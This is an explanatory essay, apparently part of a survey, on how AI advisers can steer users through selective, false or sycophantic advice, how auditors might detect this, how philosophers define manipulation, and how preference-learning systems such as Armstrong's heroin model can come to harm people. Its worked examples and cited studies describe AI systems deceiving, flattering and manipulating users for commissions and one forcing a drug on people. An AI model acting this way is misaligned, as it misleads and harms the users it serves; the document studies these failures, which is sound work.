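*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that AI advisers differ from the prosecutor because language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. The paper therefore uses Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, in which the adviser can say anything without penalty. Cheap talk can still give the user some information if her interests and the adviser's are close. Suppose that the truth is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and that the adviser wants the user's estimate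 to be 0.12 too high. The most it can credibly tell her is whether the number is above or below 0.26. In the pottery case, the user learns nothing from cheap talk because the assistant wants the same choice whatever θ is.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, where they treat a company as committing to a rule when it fixes a model's weights and deploys it. Fixed weights stop the company from changing the rule during a conversation, but the user also has to know what the rule is, and she cannot learn that from the weights. She would need outside audits or a long record of past advice. If she has neither, the 60 per cent is best treated as an upper limit, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no weaker form of commitment lets a sender gain more from a receiver who updates correctly.

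Collina and colleagues also study whether competition between biased assistants would protect her. They assume that some weighted sum of the assistants' utility functions, plus a constant, comes close to her own. Under this assumption, if a perfectly aligned assistant could have led her to her best choice, she can find that choice in any equilibrium of the competition. Suppose the studio sponsors one assistant and the pool another, and each assistant values her enjoyment plus an equal commission. The average of their utility functions is her enjoyment plus a constant, because she always triggers exactly one commission. If the assistants valued only their commissions, no weighted sum of their utility functions would depend on θ, and the guarantee would not apply. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this approach to many users and finds that in a personalised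 market, competing assistants have to reveal everything to win each user.

The assistant must also know something about θ that she doesn't, and real systems may not. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared film viewers' guesses about how they would rate films with a recommender's predictions. A viewer's single guess predicted her later rating better than all the recommender's signals combined, and adding it to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter. Most of the films came from the hundred that the recommender had ranked highest for that viewer, which made it hard for the recommender to tell them apart. People also have long experience of films, so the result probably applies less to a user who has never touched clay.

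Language models can already act as the persuader to some extent. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models came closer to the theory's predictions about what to disclose. The receivers were also language models, which do not update their beliefs perfectly. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) applies the theory to ordinary dialogue, where the persuader makes no commitment in advance. Its instructions to the models give the example of an academic who recommends every excellent student and just under half of the weak ones. One student in three is excellent, so the p/(1 − p) rule sets the limit for weak students at one half.

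### False advice to a user who trusts it

The results change if the user is wrong about how the assistant works. Suppose it recommends pottery to everyone, while she believes it always reports θ truthfully. Her probability for θ = 1 rises from 0.3 to 1, and she takes the class expecting an evening worth 1. On average, she gets 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 she would have gotten without an assistant. A user who knew that it recommended pottery to everyone would have ignored the advice and gone swimming.

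The user reasons correctly from the recommendation, given what she believes about its source. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes the same point about chatbots that agree too readily. When a user mentions a hypothesis, the chatbot produces examples that fit it. If she takes them for an unbiased sample and updates by Bayes' rule, she becomes more confident in the hypothesis, even though the chatbot would have found supporting examples for any hypothesis she mentioned.

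In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how far a chatbot can shift a user's beliefs. The user starts out 50 per cent sure of a claim about the world, but the same reasoning would apply to a claim about her tastes. In each round, she voices an opinion, and the chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 0.6. When it replies impartially, it reports one of them at random. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make that up.

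Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 100-round conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

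Restricting the chatbot to true statements made these cases rarer but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which truths to report. A system can therefore mislead a user with true statements alone if she misunderstands how it chooses them.

Chandra and colleagues then had the user correctly understand how the chatbot chooses its replies, except that she didn't know how often it was sycophantic. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of the replies were sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues compare this to the prosecutor's success with the judge.

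If a user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and her model of the chatbot is correct, then of all the times she becomes at least 99 per cent sure of something, she is wrong at most one time in a hundred. So if she starts at 50 per cent, her chance of ever becoming that sure of a given falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. These limits do not apply to a user who mistakes a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial one.

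### Control over what she gets to try

Suppose the pool is paying the assistant instead. If it plans her evenings and never offers pottery, she gets no evidence about θ and her probability stays at 0.3. With only one evening, she loses nothing, but over ten she gets 5.00 instead of the 6.15 she could expect from trying pottery first.

Her belief stays at 0.3 only if she draws no conclusion from the assistant's silence. If she thinks the assistant would have offered pottery to anyone who would love it, she will take the silence as proof that θ = 0 and be misled in the same way as the user who trusted a false recommendation.

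A provider can also let people try new things in combinations from which they learn little. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose tastes are fixed but unknown to her. She tries bundles of goods and estimates what each good is worth to her by fitting a linear regression to her past experiences. Her estimates change when a bundle turns out better or worse than she expected.

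Suppose the studio offers pottery only with live music, and the user overrates the pottery by 0.3 and underrates the music by 0.3. On average, the evening is as good as she expected, so she has no reason to correct either mistake. A class without music would have shown her that she overrates pottery. In the model, consumers learn most from trying one good at a time.

The studio could design such a bundle only if it knew both her true tastes and her mistaken estimates. Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider that knows neither can still slow her learning by repeating the combinations that dominate her past experience. Recommenders that favour popular items do something similar. A provider can help her learn faster by breaking up those combinations.

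If the studio has to offer a trial, it can decide how much the trial reveals. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse a firm whose customers are unsure how well its product matches their tastes, which is equivalent to uncertainty about θ. The best trial for the firm discourages only customers who should certainly not buy and leaves everyone else just willing to buy. As with the recommendation rule, customers gain nothing from the trial on average.

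A platform can also use its control of information to help people explore. *Incentivized Exploration with Stochastic Covariates* (2024) models a platform that knows how every past choice turned out, while each user sees only its recommendations. Users want whatever looks best now, but the platform wants some of them to try uncertain products so that later recommendations improve. Roughly, a user will try a recommended product if it looks good enough to her after she takes the recommendation itself into account.

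### What a choice seems to say about her

So far, the user has cared only about how much she will enjoy the evening. If she also cares about what her choices reveal about her, as in self-signalling, the assistant can change her choice by changing what she thinks that choice would reveal.

Suppose again that she would be pleased to discover that she loves pottery, with V equal to θ and λ = 1. At first, she thinks that signing up would reveal nothing about θ, so she compares 0.3 with 0.5 and goes swimming. The assistant then tells her that when people get the chance to take a class, 60 per cent of those who would love pottery sign up, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, signing up would raise her probability for θ = 1 to 0.56, and going swimming would lower it to 0.18. Adding these changes to her expected enjoyment gives:

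- pottery: 0.3 + (0.56 − 0.30) = 0.56
- swimming: 0.5 + (0.18 − 0.30) = 0.38

She signs up. Having done so, she believes that she probably prefers pottery, though she hasn't been to a class yet.

The statistic can mislead her even if it is true, because it describes people who signed up for their own reasons, while she signed up because the statistic made signing up flattering. If all 100 users hear it and sign up, enrolment is no evidence about θ, and only 30 of them will love the class. A user who corrected for that motive, as Prelec and Bodner assume people do, would keep her probability at 0.3 and go swimming.

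The system also learns from her choices. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who skip tempting content so that an algorithm will learn what they really value. Only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile. A person may therefore turn down something she would have enjoyed in order to influence future recommendations.

### Testing for steering with average beliefs

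An auditor might hope to detect steering by asking users for their beliefs before and after they talk to the assistant. Bayes' rule implies a simple test. Let m be any message that the user might receive, counting silence as a message. Her posterior after m is:

P(θ = 1 | m) = P(m and θ = 1) / P(m).

To find her average posterior, we multiply each posterior by the probability of its message and add up the results. The P(m) terms cancel:

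average posterior = Σ P(m) × P(θ = 1 | m) = Σ P(m and θ = 1) = P(θ = 1).

The last step holds because she always receives exactly one of the messages. Her average posterior therefore equals her prior, so she cannot expect advice to make her keener on pottery. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property "Bayes plausible". The table applies the test to the 100 users.

| Case | Posterior for θ = 1 | Average posterior | Users who choose pottery | Average utility of the evening |
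|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full information | 1 for 30 users, 0 for 70 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.65 |
| Selective advice, rule known | 0.5 for 60 users, 0 for 40 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.5 |
| False advice, fully trusted | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Pottery never offered | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Signing up made flattering | 0.56 | 0.56 | 100 | 0.3 |

The test detects the false advice and the flattering statistic, because both push the average well above 0.3. But selective advice and the withheld option pass it, as full information does, so the test is not enough on its own to identify steering. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse of the rule: any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can result from some way of giving information. An assistant can therefore keep the average right and still choose the pattern of beliefs that best serves its objective.

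Some lies also pass this test. Suppose the assistant picks 30 of the 100 users at random, tells them they would love pottery, and tells the rest they wouldn't. If they all believe the assistant, their average posterior is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Yet their average utility is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44, which is lower than with no advice.

Honest advice can fail the test if users start with the wrong prior. If 80 of the 100 users would love pottery, telling each of them the truth raises their average belief from 0.3 to 0.8. A failure therefore shows that users had wrong beliefs about themselves or about the assistant, and the auditor still has to find out which. The test also needs many users or many occasions. One user's jump from 0.3 to 0.6 is not evidence of a failure, since good evidence often moves people that far.

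A stricter test would compare the advice with how things turn out. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. The random lies fail this test, because only 30 per cent of the people told they would love pottery do. But the assistant passes if it tells 60 users that they have a 50 per cent chance of loving pottery and half of them do.

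Jain and Perchet (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*. In one of their examples, the true chance of rain is 80 per cent after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one. An expert who mixes these cases and forecasts only 60 or 40 per cent can pass the test while revealing less than she knows. If the penalty for failing is large enough, an informed expert can, over time, do as well as a persuader who had committed to a rule. This partly answers the objection that AI assistants cannot commit, because users who check an assistant's record can give it a reason to stick to a selective rule.

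Checking outcomes also requires someone to observe them. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), each user has her own software agent, which trusts a platform less if the platform's past recommendations turned out worse than claimed. The agent observes the true value of only the item she consumes, and its corrections can lag when the platform changes what it offers. It could learn that a recommended class had been disappointing, but it would have no record of how much she would have enjoyed one that no platform offered her.

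The average-posterior rule doesn't require the source to be committed to a policy, but it does require the user to have a correct model of her source and θ to stay fixed. Suppose months of encouragement turned half of the 70 users with θ = 0 into people who love pottery. Then 65 of the 100 would love it, and a user who understood what had happened would be right to raise her probability of loving it from 0.3 to 0.65. She would fail the test even though all her beliefs were correct.

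## When is such influence manipulation rather than information?

We can use adaptive utility to predict how the user's choice will change when her beliefs about θ do, but the theory doesn't distinguish fair ways of changing those beliefs from unfair ones. A friend who has watched her enjoy the clay and an assistant that lies for a commission may raise her probability for θ = 1 by the same amount. Writers on manipulation have proposed several criteria: whether the influence misinforms her or makes her worse off, whether the system gains from it and intends it, whether it is hidden or bypasses her reasoning, and whether she would object if she knew about it.

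Three cases from the previous section are useful tests of this distinction. In the first, the assistant gives selective advice under a rule that the users know. In the second, it gives false advice that they all trust. In the third, an assistant paid by the pool withholds experience by never offering pottery. Each case has the same 100 users, 30 of whom would love pottery. Selective advice sends 60 of the 100 to the pottery class.

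A fourth case is harder to classify. Suppose the studio pays the assistant only for users who enjoy the class and fines it for each one who asks for a refund. The assistant now earns most by telling every user the truth, which gives them the full 0.65 on average. Its only objective is the money, and it doesn't tell users about the arrangement.

### Does the influence misinform her or make her worse off?

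The Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's probability and the truth, is one measure of how accurate beliefs are. Here the truth is 1 for users who would love pottery and 0 for the rest. With no advice, the score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. False advice raises it to 0.70, true advice lowers it to 0, and withholding pottery leaves it at 0.21.

Selective advice lowers the score to 0.15, so the users' beliefs become more accurate on average. They still gain nothing, because the extra accuracy doesn't help them choose. The 40 who learn that they wouldn't love pottery were going to swim anyway, and the 60 who hear it recommended have no reason to prefer either evening. Despite the average improvement, 30 users with θ = 0 end up with less accurate beliefs, because their probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

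Whether influence makes someone worse off depends on what we compare it with. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition by Richens and colleagues on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. On average, false advice leaves each user 0.2 worse off than no advice, while selective advice leaves her no worse off than no advice but 0.15 worse off than honest advice. Withholding ten evenings of experience lowers a user's expected utility by 1.15 if she would have tried pottery on her own, but has no effect on it if she would never have heard of the class.

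The right comparison seems to depend on what the assistant owes the user. We expect a stranger only to avoid leaving us worse off, but a doctor should use their knowledge for our benefit. An assistant that presents itself as the user's adviser is more like the doctor, so the missing 0.15 should count against it.

The comparison is even harder for real systems. For a social media feed, as Carroll and colleagues point out, "without the system" could mean random posts, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Comparing a person with her earlier self doesn't work either, because people also change without the system, often for the better. It is also unclear whether manipulation has to be harmful. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, partly because people rarely bother to switch. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms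 people's autonomy even if the outcome is good.

### Does the system gain from the influence and intend it?

Carroll and colleagues define incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph of the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the score that the system maximises. Roughly, a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if a path runs from its decisions through that thing to its score. In the pottery case, the path is:

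recommendation → her belief about θ → her choice → commission

All four cases contain a path like this. So does the case of an assistant whose only objective is her enjoyment, because her enjoyment depends on her choice, which depends on her beliefs. The presence of an incentive to influence her therefore doesn't distinguish manipulation from help. A system may also fail to act on an incentive, and one with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance.

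Requiring intention excludes such accidents. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses this definition to interpret the Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and stresses that the definition doesn't require the system to reason as a human does.

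Ashton's more detailed definition requires that the system has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. An assistant that recommends pottery for a commission meets all four conditions, since it could have stayed silent, sees whether the user enrols, predicts that she will, and earns its commission if she does. The truthful assistant in the fourth case also meets them.

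These conditions are hard to check in a language model because nobody can directly read its objective or its model of the world. An auditor could instead look at how its behaviour adapts. If the commission moved from the studio to the pool and the model then told similar users to swim, the auditor would have good evidence that the advice was aimed at earning the commission.

Carroll and colleagues object to treating all intended influence as manipulation, as a cautious designer might, because much useful software works by influencing people. For example, a system that orders maths exercises to help students learn has to change what they believe, and a person may ask a recommender to get her more interested in maths.

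### Deception in causal games

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a formal definition of deception that Ward and other colleagues had developed. It applies to structural causal games, which are causal graphs in which several agents make decisions and receive utilities, and it refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring its policy to some alternative, so that it would be willing to switch if the outcome were certain anyway. Agent S then deceives agent T about a claim if:

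1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

Their main example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, then T sees this and decides whether to attack. T does best by attacking only if S is weak. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, and another 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

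In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending and would get only 1 by retreating. When a weak S defends, T does not attack, just as it would not if it had observed that S was strong, so T has a false belief. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat, so S defends to prevent the attack. S doesn't believe it is strong, so all three conditions hold.

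Yet T correctly keeps its probability at 0.9, because it knows that S always defends and so learns nothing from seeing S defend. T counts as deceived only because the definition infers beliefs from actions.

Selective advice works the same way. A user with θ = 0 who hears the recommendation takes the class, as she would if she knew she would love it. She therefore counts as believing θ = 1, even though she gives it a probability of only 0.5. By this definition, the assistant deceives 30 users, although they could reasonably object that they knew the odds.

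False advice deceives 70 users, and the other 30 end up with a true belief. Withholding experience deceives nobody, because a user who never gets the chance to take a class will swim whatever she learns about θ. So manipulation must be broader than deception to cover this case. Carroll and colleagues also treat deception as a special case of manipulation, pointing out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes.

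Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of preventing deception. In their second game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and T bets on what it is. S gains when T is right, but one time in ten S would gain more from a particular wrong bet. When they trained S as if its message had no effect on T's bet, S had no reason to deceive or inform T, and the agents learned nothing. When they checked each policy against the definition of deception and rejected the deceptive ones, S learned to report the number honestly. The games were small enough for a program to check every possibility.

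In that game, T would win nine bets in ten by following the deceptive adviser but only one in three by guessing. An adviser can therefore deceive people and still leave them better off than if it had given no advice.

### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Philosophers have mostly studied manipulation between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several accounts on which manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as people imagine. None of our four cases fits these accounts, because the user reasons by Bayes' rule throughout. Widening the accounts to include any non-rational influence would make them cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and even dressing up for a job interview.

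Massimo Renzo suggests instead that a manipulator uses a person's reasoning to stop her from responding properly to her reasons. False advice fits this account well. Whether selective advice fits depends on which reasons we mean, because every user responds correctly to her evidence, but 30 of them take a class even though they have stronger reason to swim.

An influential account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. By this definition, false advice and withheld experience are manipulation, but advice selected by a rule the person knows is not. The usual counterexamples are nagging and guilt trips, which are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, rather than the influence itself, but a teenager nagging for a phone doesn't hide that intention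 either.

It is also unclear what a user must be unaware of for an AI system's influence to count as covert. Carroll and colleagues mention the system's decision procedure, its training and even the fact that it is operating as possibilities. The truthful assistant hides only its payment. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

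On a third account, manipulation is trickery. Robert Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and guilt falls short if the person has done nothing wrong. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says it avoids the counterexamples to the view that manipulation is hidden influence, but ultimately rejects it. Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Noggle defines manipulation by what the influencer intends. An assistant therefore manipulates a user if it recommends pottery while wrongly thinking she would hate it, even if she ends up loving it, but not if it sincerely overrates her chances.

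Trickery doesn't cover nagging, peer pressure or emotional blackmail, so several other philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. We can represent pressure without changing the user's beliefs about θ. Suppose the assistant makes her feel guilty about missing pottery. If the guilt takes more than 0.2 off the value of a swim, she goes to the class, although she still values it at only 0.3. A theory based only on beliefs about θ wouldn't count this as manipulation. The broader definition does, but it doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

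### Would she object if she knew?

Alan Strudler proposes that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person doesn't know how it works. To apply this, we can imagine telling the user what rule the assistant follows and who pays the assistant. She would go back to swimming if its advice had been false, but would have no reason to change her plans if it had told her the truth for profit.

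With selective advice, she already knows the assistant's rule and still follows the recommendation. But given a choice of rules, she would choose honesty, which is worth 0.65 to her instead of 0.5. She can therefore accept each recommendation while objecting to the rule behind it.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. Its experiment suggests that concealment can matter a great deal. In the experiment, 488 people asked a language model for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives, and their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's objective than those of people without it.

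The interface revealed tactics and incentives together and was also designed to explain possible harms, so the result doesn't show which kind of information made people resist. The experiment also didn't include an honest adviser with something to gain. A user who learned about the commission in our fourth case might distrust true advice and miss an evening she would have loved. Anger at the disclosure would then be poor evidence of manipulation.

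Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. A platform could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Both questions rely on users' own standards, but the platform may profit from ignoring their answers, and approval afterwards means less if the influence has changed what they value.

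### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies the criteria to the four cases. "Yes" means that the case meets the criterion.

| Criterion | Selective advice, rule known | False advice, trusted | Pottery never offered | True advice for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs become less accurate | Not on average, but yes for 30 users | Yes, on average | No | No |
| Worse off than with no assistant | Not on average, but yes for 30 users | Yes, on average | Yes, if she would have tried pottery | No |
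| Worse off than with honest advice | Yes, on average | Yes, on average | Yes, on average | No |
| System has an incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System intends the influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception in a causal game | Yes, for 30 users | Yes, for 70 users | No | No |
| Hidden from the user | No | Yes | Yes | Only the payment |
| Bypasses her reasoning | No | No | No | No |
| Trickery | Arguably, for 30 users | Yes, for 70 users | Arguably not | No |
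| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| She would object if she knew | To the rule, not to the advice | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

One source of disagreement about selective advice is whether we judge single recommendations or the rule that produces them. Each recommendation is real evidence, and the user interprets it correctly, but the assistant picked the rule to bring in commissions rather than to help her choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar worry that advertisers may manipulate people through their choice of which accurate facts to mention.

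The other source is the comparison with honest advice, which matters only if the user is entitled to such advice. If a salesperson everyone knows is on commission followed the same rule, we would probably call it ordinary selling, but it looks more like manipulation in an assistant that claims to work for the user.

It would be odd to call the true advice manipulation, because an honest friend with the same knowledge would have told the user the same thing. But the assistant is honest only because of how the studio pays it. If the studio went back to paying for every enrolment, the assistant would do better by giving selective or false advice. So the user has good reason to want to know how it is paid, even while its advice is good.

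### Can manipulation be defined at all?

A significant minority of philosophers think that manipulation is too varied to define. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes argues that the everyday concept rests on a mistaken picture of agency. He wants a definition precise enough to build into the motives of a future AI, so that the AI could talk to people without manipulating what they want.

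Suppose Bob lies to someone about what a button does, and she presses it. Byrnes thinks we call this manipulation because we trace the action back to Bob's free will instead of hers. This treats a person's will as uncaused. But desires have causes, including hormones, culture and other people, so tracing an action to its origin can't separate good influence from bad. He adds that people tend to say "counsel" when they approve of an influence and "manipulation" when they don't. An AI with the same habit could gradually shift human values and classify everything it did as counsel.

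Byrnes also rejects several replacements. One is to penalise an AI for any difference between what a person wants and what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but even plain facts can change what people want. Another is to require the AI to be indifferent to what she ends up wanting. He thinks such an AI would explain things badly, because teaching someone a difficult idea means working to change her beliefs, and her desires partly depend on her beliefs.

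One reader replied that deception, at least, can be defined without free will. On the reader's definition, A deceives B if A says things that predictably give B false beliefs, and B acts on them in a way that serves A's preferences. Byrnes answered that he meant his discussion of free will as background, and that his main argument was that the replacements fail. The reader seems to be right about cases where θ is fixed. The pottery user's true preference is then the same whatever caused her beliefs, so we can ask whether the advice led her towards it. The reply is less useful when the influence changes θ, which is closer to what worries Byrnes.

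Another reader suggested calling a change of opinion legitimate if it satisfies van Fraassen's reflection principle. Under this principle, a person's current probability for a claim should be q on the supposition that she will later give it probability q. Getting drunk is an exception, because she shouldn't trust her drunken opinions. But selective advice satisfies the principle, since half of the users who end up at 0.5 would love pottery. False advice violates it only from the viewpoint of someone who knows the assistant's rule, because a user who trusts the assistant expects her later certainty to be correct.

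In the most promising reply to Byrnes, a reader proposed that the outcome of counsel depends on the person receiving it. A manipulator may adapt its arguments to each listener, but it leads them all to the same outcome. In the pottery case, we can measure this dependence as the share of users with θ = 1 who take the class minus the share with θ = 0 who do. The result is 1 for honest advice, 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 for selective advice, and 0 for both false advice and withheld experience. This measure doesn't require an uncaused will, and it classifies true advice given for profit as counsel.

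This measure has limits even when θ is fixed. It is also 0 when nobody gives any advice, so it can't distinguish harmless silence from self-interested silence. And good advice about facts should sometimes lead everyone to the same choice. If the pool water were contaminated, an honest assistant would tell every user to stay away, whatever their tastes.

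## Why might a system that learns preferences try to influence them?

An assistant that earns a commission on pottery classes has a reason to steer its user towards them. Researchers have proposed assistants with no such aim, which start out unsure what the user wants, estimate θ from what she says and does, and try to give her what she would like. These assistants can still gain from influencing her. Some of this influence helps her, such as getting her to try something new. But an assistant that misreads her behaviour, or whose score depends on preferences it can change, may score higher by changing her than by giving her what she wants.

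### When only the system is unsure

The usual model of such an assistant is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a fixed parameter θ that only the human can see. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the human act.

Suppose the pottery user knows her θ and the assistant gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.3. If she signs up for a class, it infers that θ = 1 and can book more classes for her. It gains nothing by misleading her, because any loss to her is also a loss to it. It also can't change her beliefs about θ, because she already knows it, and the model doesn't allow θ itself to change.

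Researchers have since made these games much larger but kept this assumption. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a few earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten possible values of θ or fewer, while its own environment has about 10^400. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human still has private knowledge of what she wants. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one at all.

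### When the user is learning too

In the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, the human is also unsure of θ. Each round, she proposes an option based on the rewards she has had so far. The robot never sees those rewards, but it decides which option she gets.

The model still assumes that θ is fixed. It also assumes that the user learns only from the rewards she experiences, so she draws no conclusions about herself from what the robot picks for her. This assumption doesn't hold for a user who trusts her assistant's recommendations.

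One simple robot always gives her the option she has proposed most often. This works well if she knows her preferences and only occasionally proposes the wrong option, and the total reward she can expect to lose stays below a fixed limit however long they continue. But if she is still learning, the same rule can leave her stuck with the worse option. Chan and colleagues prove this for a choice between an option of known value and one of unknown value. Suppose the pool is the known option, pottery is the unknown one, and her first pottery class happens to fall on a bad night. She goes back to the pool, the robot keeps booking it, and she never takes the second class that would have corrected her impression.

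A better robot makes her try every option at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise gives her the one she proposes most often. As long as she most often proposes whatever has been best on average so far, they will eventually choose the best option almost every time.

Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds, where each round gave a reward of 1 or 0. One simulated person usually proposed the option with the best results so far and otherwise picked at random. A robot with a correct model of how this person learned increased their total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed the person already knew their preferences reduced it by 3.95. For four of the five learning strategies tested, help based on this mistaken assumption was worse than no help.

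In one version, the robot could either choose for the person or let them choose. After training, it first picked a range of options so that the person would get a good idea of each, then watched what they chose, and finally settled on the option that seemed best. This robot deliberately changes what the person believes about θ because better beliefs lead to choices that reveal what they like. However, Chan and colleagues tested the robot only on simulated people, all of whom followed simple strategies.

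### The heroin model

A system can do much more harm if it is wrong about how behaviour reflects preferences. Stuart Armstrong describes an extreme case in *Heroin model*, a forum post about an AI that estimates a person's utility function and assumes it cannot change that function. The AI decides only whether to force heroin on the person, who then takes one of five actions, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. These actions matter only as evidence of what the person prefers.

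A preference can be simple, meaning that it is the same whatever the AI does, or it can have two parts and depend on whether the AI forces heroin on the person. There are 25 possibilities in all, including these four:

| Possible preference | Value of forcing heroin | Value of not forcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly likes heroin | 2 | −2 |
| Mildly dislikes it | −1 | 1 |
| Strongly dislikes it | −2 | 2 |
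| Strongly likes it if the AI forces it, mildly dislikes it otherwise | 2 | 1 |

At first, the AI gives mild dislike and strong dislike a probability of 0.45 each. The other 23 possibilities share the remaining 0.1. Even if all of that 0.1 went to a strong liking for heroin, the expected values would be:

- forcing heroin: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15
- not forcing it: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

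The AI therefore leaves the person alone.

The AI then learns how people behave. If it forces heroin on them, they desperately seek more, and if it doesn't, they mildly avoid the drug. The AI assumes that people always act on their preferences, and only the two-part preference in the last row fits both facts. By Bayes' rule, that preference now has a probability of 1, however unlikely it seemed before. Forcing heroin is worth 2 and not forcing it is worth 1, so the AI forces it. According to its model, the AI has satisfied a preference that the person had all along.

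The AI goes wrong because it assumes the wrong link between preferences and behaviour. Forced heroin makes people seek more of it whatever they preferred before, so seeking it is not evidence of what they wanted. If the AI has this correct assumption and the same prior, people's mild avoidance when left alone rules out a simple strong dislike and leaves a simple mild dislike with a probability of at least 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Forcing heroin is then worth at most −0.45 and not forcing it is worth 1, so the AI leaves people alone.

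Armstrong points out that the AI cannot discover this mistake by watching people, because sufficiently complicated preferences can make any behaviour look rational. In his example, the AI treats people worse because it has learned to predict them more accurately.

The main objection in the comments was that the person's behaviour doesn't show how the two halves of the two-part preference compare in scale, because the person never gets to choose whether the AI forces heroin on them. If we subtract 1,000 from the half that applies after forced heroin, the person will behave in the same way, but forcing heroin will be worth −998 and the AI won't do it. The AI's decision therefore depends on which version of the preference its prior gives more weight to.

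Adding a constant to the utilities under one value of θ did not change the user's choice between pottery and swimming, because her choice could not affect θ. Here the AI's action determines which value's utilities apply, so adding the constant can reverse the AI's decision.

Armstrong replied that any comparison of utility functions needs a common scale, and that a method for finding one might also work for the two halves. He had first imagined the AI judging the size of a reward by how hard people try to get it, which would make forced heroin look valuable. His critic asked why desperate seeking should show that heroin is good, when it could equally show that going without it has become terrible. The critic suggested looking at events that people can influence. If a rational person tries neither to cause nor to prevent an event, they presumably value both outcomes about equally, so the AI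 has no reason to interfere with it.

They also disagreed about Armstrong's claim that the AI makes people's preferences "easier to satisfy". He thought that replacing someone's wishes about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin would make their preferences easier to satisfy. The critic replied that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could supply. Armstrong then said that heroin was only the first step, because the AI could later offer an addict heroin for saying that some convenient reward function was their true one. If the AI assumed that addicts answer rationally, it would accept the answer as true. The critic expected a precise version of this argument to fail because of the same problem with constants.

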